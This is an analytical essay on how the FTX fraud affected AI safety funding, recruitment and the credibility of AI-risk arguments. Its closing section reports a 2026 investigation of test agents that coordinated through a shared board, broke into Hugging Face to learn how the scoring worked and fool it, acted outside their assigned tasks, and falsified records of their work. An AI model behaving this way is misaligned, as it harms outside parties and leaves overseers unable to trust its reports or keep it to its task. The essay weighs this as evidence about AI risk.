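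The results only rank the messages against each other, so a message could come last and still persuade people. Respondents said what would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, but the study didn't measure whether they did. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so a single message could shift its average. The mental health theme scored lower because of one badly received message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme rose to the middle of the scale. A better message about extinction might have helped that theme too, though Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the subject mattered more than the style.

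People also don't always act on their concerns. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a more useful theme for campaigners than jobs, because people in both parties care about children's safety and all three messages about children did about equally well.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they say that warnings of extinction moved them to act. They therefore had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail with everyone else. They hope that people who are angry about jobs or chatbots will demand rules that also reduce the larger danger. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a law that keeps children away from AI companions could satisfy those voters without doing anything about superintelligence.

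The paper offers three explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience of an AI takeover. All three would apply even if FTX had never existed, and the test didn't mention donors or effective altruism. The paper is therefore good evidence that campaigners have reasons to change their arguments, but not that the scandal is one of them. If campaigners follow its advice, they will sound more like the AI ethics researchers who complained in 2022 that nobody was paying attention to present harms.

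### Did AI safety lose money and talent?

Kahn warned in November 2022 that if effective altruism fell into disrepute, AI safety might have "a lot less money" and attract fewer talented students.

Effective altruism lost standing among its own members. About half of those surveyed in December 2022 had concerns about the organisations at its centre, although 47% thought the community had responded well so far and only 21% disagreed. A longer study in October 2023 reported "a clear and sizable deterioration" across various measures of the movement's health. The damage was less evident on campuses. When the Centre for Effective Altruism asked student organisers in May 2023 how worried they were about their group's image, the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

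AI safety lost FTX's own donations because FTX went bankrupt, whatever anyone thought of the movement. The loss was potentially huge. If the Future Fund had gone on to give between $100 million and $1 billion a year, with 15% still going to AI, the field would have received between $15 million and $150 million annually, compared with the roughly $42 million that all effective altruist donors had been giving before the fund existed. Kahn's prediction was about disrepute, so it depends on whether other donors left too.

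AI safety organisations mostly did not respond to the association. One organisation told effective altruism's fundraisers in 2023 that interest in donating had increased, possibly because more people had become interested in longtermist causes. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months, nearly as much as the whole movement had been giving to AI risk in a year. Governments had also started funding the work. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Some of that money was for building up British AI, but none of it depended on effective altruism's reputation.

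Recruitment rose too. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2022, two months before the collapse, and about 1,100 in 2025. These estimates are rough, and he may have missed more people in the earlier count, when the field was less organised. Even so, the near tripling makes it unlikely that students stayed away in large numbers.

Kahn was therefore wrong about which way money and talent would move, though the scandal could still have left the field smaller than it would otherwise have been. ChatGPT appeared soon after his newsletter and gave students, donors and governments a reason to care about AI that was unrelated to effective altruism. Kahn had assumed that AI safety would depend on the movement for recruits, which was reasonable at the time but became less true within months.

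The field may soon depend on a few rich people again. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which is presumably mostly in the company's shares. Their donations could exceed anything Bankman-Fried promised, but a fall in the share price could shrink them even without fraud.

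## Does the fraud count against the arguments for AI risk?

How dangerous AI is depends on what the systems can do and whether people can control them, and Bankman-Fried's crimes changed neither. But few people can check the case for AI risk in detail, so most have to decide how far to trust those who make it, and it is reasonable to reconsider that trust after a scandal. Critics of effective altruism gave three reasons to trust the movement less: its members had not seen the fraud coming, rich donors had shaped the research on AI, and the reasoning that made extinction so important could also excuse theft.

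### Missing the threat to their own fund

In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be". He was therefore sceptical that they could predict threats to far more complex and distant systems.

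The argument has some force because the fund's probabilities for AI were Beckstead's personal judgements, and nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against a record of earlier ones. An outsider can assess such a forecast by little except how good the forecaster's judgement has been on other subjects. The fund's team had unusually good access to FTX and strong reasons to want to judge it correctly.

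Effective altruists replied that Cowen was using "existential risk" in two senses, and that someone can be bad at spotting threats to an organisation but good at spotting threats to humanity, because the two have little in common. One parody imagined a journalist asking why anyone should trust a climatologist's forecasts for 2200 when he had failed to predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. Defenders added that Bankman-Fried was working hard to hide the fraud, and that most effective altruists' mistake was never trying to estimate the chance that FTX would collapse, rather than estimating it badly.

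That last reply isn't very reassuring, because people who never considered the risk that ruined them may have overlooked something important about AI too. The parody is also a little unfair to Cowen, because the Future Fund was asking people to rely on its general good sense much more than a climatologist has to. A climatologist can point to well-tested physics and a long series of measurements instead.

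Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to work out how much missing the fraud should lower a reader's trust in the fund's team. Suppose the reader starts out thinking the team are equally likely to be good or poor judges of risk. The reader then multiplies those even odds by the ratio of a good judge's chance of missing the fraud to a poor judge's. If a good judge would miss it 90% of the time and a poor one 98%, the odds become 90 to 98, and the reader's trust falls from 50% to about 48%. If the figures are 50% and 95%, it falls to about 34%.

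These percentages are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how detectable the fraud was. Professional investors put about $2 billion into FTX without detecting it, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia, according to *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022), a blog post by an effective altruist. Forecasters did no better. In early 2022, about 40 people on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of FTX defaulting on customers' funds that year at 1%, according to *How could we have avoided this*, a discussion on the movement's forum. One event can't prove that 1% was wrong, but most people who thought about the question clearly weren't worried.

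The blog post nevertheless argues that comparing effective altruists with investors excuses them too easily. Sequoia makes many risky bets and expects some to fail, so it risked only its investment and mild embarrassment. Effective altruists had far more to lose, because FTX was one of their largest sources of money and they had lent Bankman-Fried their reputation. Some of them evaluated companies for a living, and they could also have hired outsiders to evaluate FTX. The post suggests that nobody did this because the movement is a collection of separate groups and it wasn't clear whose job it was.

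Some leaders also had information that the investors may have lacked. Within days of the bankruptcy, Semafor published *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. TIME's longer investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, found that from 2018 on, people had told the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of Alameda. TIME reported that Beckstead, who later supplied the fund's probabilities for AI, was among the leaders who had heard such warnings.

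A former Alameda employee objected in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. That is right, so the warnings were about Bankman-Fried's character, not stolen deposits. But a good judge of risk who heard them would have been less willing to depend on him, even without suspecting a crime. The 50% and 95% figures seem closer to the truth than the 90% and 98% ones for leaders who had been warned, though even 90% is probably too low for a student with a small grant.

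Less trust in the forecasters doesn't reduce the danger to zero. Suppose the reader would accept the fund's 15% chance of catastrophe (if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070) from a good judge, and would otherwise go with a personal estimate of 1%. Averaging the two according to trust gives these results:

| Good judge misses the fraud | Poor judge misses it | Trust in the team | Reader's estimate of catastrophe |
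|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | Before the collapse | 50% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 98% | 48% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 34% | 5.8% |

Even on the harsher assumptions, the reader's estimate falls by only about a quarter. A reader who gave the fund's opinion no weight, or who relied on scientists with no connection to FTX, such as Geoffrey Hinton, has no reason to revise their estimate.

The calculation also assumes that poor judges exaggerate the danger, which isn't obvious. The team underestimated the threat from FTX, and if they did the same with AI, the true risk would be higher than they thought. A critic could answer that it suited the team to believe their donor was honest, and that it may also have suited them to believe their work was saving the world. I think this is the most damaging version of Cowen's argument, but it is a suspicion about motives, and people can test it only by examining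 the team's reasons.

Cowen also preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions about existential risk, because he thought many of the real sources of that risk were hubris and human frailty. Someone who fears AI can agree with all of that, since overconfident people running badly governed companies might let a dangerous technology get out of control.

### What the donors' money bought

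Gebru's essay appeared in Wired on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote, and she named Bankman-Fried, Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz and several others as billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AI apocalypse. She argued that their money had shaped the whole field in ways that harm marginalised people.

Gebru described this influence at each stage of a researcher's career. Effective altruists paid for student groups at elite universities, some of which taught classes on AI safety. The movement's careers charity listed technical safety research and AI governance as its top two recommendations. Graduates could then join companies such as Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, mostly from donors linked to the movement. Researchers who stayed in universities could compete for $100,000 in prizes at the NeurIPS safety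 workshop, an amount she had not seen in any academic discipline. She wrote that the workshop advertised the FTX Future Fund as a sponsor, so the fund probably supplied the prize money.

Gebru also blamed the same donors for the products she objected to. In 2015, Musk, Thiel and others had committed $1 billion to OpenAI to build artificial general intelligence safely. Five years later it released the language model GPT-3, and other companies raced to build larger ones. She and her colleagues warned about that race in a 2021 paper, which she says led Google to fire her and Margaret Mitchell. Her newest example was Galactica, a Meta language model meant to summarise research. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days because researchers had got it to produce papers on topics like the benefits of eating crushed glass.

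FTX could only have played a small part in this history. Bankman-Fried founded the exchange in 2019 and the Future Fund in 2022, so his money didn't start the race that Gebru says began with GPT-3. But Alameda's investment in Anthropic may have sped it up. Gebru offers little evidence that effective altruism was behind OpenAI. She mentions that Thiel and Musk spoke at the movement's conferences and that Musk praised longtermism, but people speak at conferences for many reasons.

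Her point about priorities is much stronger. Money affects what researchers study, and the Future Fund said it wanted more of them to work on its concerns. A donor who pays for 20 positions in AI safety and none in AI ethics will get more papers about extinction than about biased hiring software, whichever problem is worse. People harmed by the software have good reason to object to a few billionaires making this decision, and they would have had the same reason if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

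But nobody can tell from this whether the fear of extinction is justified. If a billionaire who is terrified of asteroids pays for telescopes, astronomers will find more asteroids and publish more papers about them, but the number heading for the Earth will stay the same. Gebru could be right that donors neglected the harms of existing systems even if future systems are extremely dangerous.

The comparison with asteroids works less well where researchers rely on judgement. Anyone with a telescope can check an asteroid's orbit, but in 2022 much of the case for AI risk consisted of arguments about systems that didn't exist. Funding can distort the apparent balance of opinion on such a question. If half of a field's 100 researchers are worried about extinction and a donor pays to bring in 30 more who share the worry, a survey will find that 62% are worried (80 out of 130), although nobody has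 learned anything new about AI. The number of worried researchers or papers is therefore a less reliable guide to the risk when a few donors have built up the field.

The Future Fund's prizes complicate this suspicion, since the fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it that the danger was negligible. Companies that sell AI also have a financial interest in reassuring the public about it, so someone who discounts every opinion with money behind it would have to discount much of that reassurance too. The philosopher Alice Crary, another critic of the movement, said in a lecture that money "doesn't reliably indicate good ideas" (Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*), but funding isn't reliable evidence against an idea either.

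One effective altruist who read Gebru's essay thought the best response would be to work on the harms she had listed, such as propaganda and the exploitation of people who label data. That work would address her complaint about priorities, but it would not settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Whether the reasoning excuses wrongdoing

Crary had earlier written the fullest version of the moral argument against longtermism, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023). Longtermism holds that each additional good life makes the world better. Crary objected that even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would then be important enough to justify "almost any means", including some that would soon cause millions of people to suffer and die.

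Someone could use this reasoning to excuse a fraud. If a quadrillion future lives are at stake, and spending a stolen $8 billion on AI safety lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, the theft would save a billion lives in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save about 1.5 million. Even if the thief counted the customers' loss as equal to 1.5 million deaths, the benefit would look almost 700 times as large as the harm.

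Crary accepts that many longtermists never contemplate anything extreme and that some oppose it, but she complains that they offer very few safeguards against their own arithmetic. In Vice, Ongweso similarly argued that someone who thinks this way would have little reason to care if a cryptocurrency business wiped out people's savings, as long as it raised enough money to save humanity. An essay in Salon (2022) warned that longtermism could "justify" actions much worse than fraud, although it distinguished a radical version of the view from the moderate one in MacAskill's book.

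It is less clear that Bankman-Fried reasoned like this. Ellison, who ran Alameda, had endorsed "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage" on her blog, which suggests that the philosophy encouraged reckless bets. But after the collapse, when the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it was. Ongweso took this as a sign of deeper commitment to longtermism. A simpler reading is that Bankman-Fried cared less about ethics of any kind than he had pretended, since plenty of people who were not longtermists have also misused customers' money.

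MacAskill answered the moral charge within days. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that effective altruists had emphasised honesty, integrity and "common-sense moral constraints" for years, and that good intentions do not excuse fraud. He added that people who think they are an exception are fooling themselves. He also admitted that he had thought it unlikely that anyone would misuse the movement's ideas to cause harm, and that he had probably been wrong.

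The word "constraints" matters in his reply because a constraint rules out the fraud whatever the benefit, so the calculation with a quadrillion people doesn't apply. If dishonesty were only a harm to be weighed against benefits, a large enough benefit would outweigh it, and longtermists can always find a large benefit. MacAskill has also argued that people who are unsure which moral theory is correct should give some weight to theories based on rules. His position is consistent, but his earlier writing allowed exceptions for some harmful jobs, which makes the constraint a weaker safeguard.

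Effective altruists disagreed about whether someone who judges actions only by their consequences would need such a constraint. In the forum discussion *How could we have avoided this*, one commenter argued that higher stakes make honesty more valuable, because someone trying to protect trillions of people needs others' trust and so loses more by getting caught. Another replied that people who expect AI to end the world in 20 or 30 years have less reason to fear getting caught, because the world may end first.

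The second commenter's argument works only with a much earlier deadline. If investigators have a 10% chance of discovering a fraud each year, they have a 93% chance of discovering it within 25 years, which should deter anyone who cares about their reputation. Over five years, the chance is only 41%, although FTX itself lasted little more than three. The lower chance is a real temptation for someone who expects the world to change completely by the end of the decade, which gives such people a good reason to treat honesty as a rule and not as a calculation.

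Critics are therefore right that longtermism without firm constraints can excuse terrible acts, but as an argument about AI risk this has two weaknesses. First, people don't need longtermism to worry about AI, since even a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today means 80 million expected deaths. Second, a number that large could also tempt someone to do wrong. Reducing the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, and a person determined to excuse a fraud could weigh those lives against the customers' losses. People could reason the same way about a pandemic, a nuclear war or any other serious threat, because the danger comes from being willing to do anything for a large enough benefit.

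The other weakness is that a bad response to a danger doesn't show that the danger isn't real. Police officers who torture a suspect to find a bomb may be doing something unforgivable, but that has no bearing on whether the bomb exists. Crary herself called the suspected fraud by longtermism's supporters "a sideshow to the main event", since her moral objections would apply just as much to donors who obeyed the law.

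By 2026 Crary was more concerned with what the reasoning might excuse at AI companies. She argued in her lecture that longtermism makes building artificial general intelligence look like philanthropy, so that its harms to workers, privacy and the environment seem unimportant by comparison. This is a fair criticism of anyone who justifies the race to build it by describing a glorious future, but not of people who want to stop the race because they think it might kill everyone.

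### AI agents in 2026

In her lecture, Crary also challenged factual claims about AI risk. She doubted that language models would improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. She argued that this would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it, and she saw no clear reason to expect language models to become "agentic". Unlike the arguments about foresight, money and morals, this one bears directly on whether AI is dangerous, and people can assess it without knowing anything about FTX.

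She gave the lecture in April 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking ability. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board, where many of them looked for ways to cheat.

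About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. But METR's team concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one assigned work to hundreds of others.

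The agents also tried to hide what they had done. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the records of their work, so they researched how to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. This matters for safety because people rely on such records to know what an AI system has done.

In 2022, Gebru's example of a dangerous new model was one that wrote absurd research papers on request. The agents of July 2026 planned over several days, divided up the work and broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. They didn't need agency in Crary's sense to do this, and whether they had it is a philosophical question. The usual argument about AI risk requires only that a system competently pursue an aim its makers didn't intend, as these agents did.

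A reader could question whether this evidence is independent of effective altruism, since METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which had taken money from FTX and returned it. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These are good reasons to treat the finer details with caution, but OpenAI itself reported the break-in and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing attack on another company. The Decoder adds that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from restricted test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

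The break-in is strong evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents to their assigned tasks, or even keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's team did not find that they wanted to hurt anyone. Most of their activity subsided as their runs ended. To threaten humanity in a similar way, future systems would have to be far more capable, still have aims their makers didn't intend, and be able to keep going when people tried to stop them. They would also need a means of killing people everywhere, and the incident doesn't show how likely that is.

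The rule that measured the loss of trust in the Future Fund can also measure how much the break-in should change a reader's mind. People who expect AI to remain under control would still expect some accidents during testing, so suppose that such an incident is only twice as likely in a world where AI eventually causes extinction as in one where it doesn't. A reader who put the chance of extinction at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and one who put it at 15% should raise it to about 26%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of 13.
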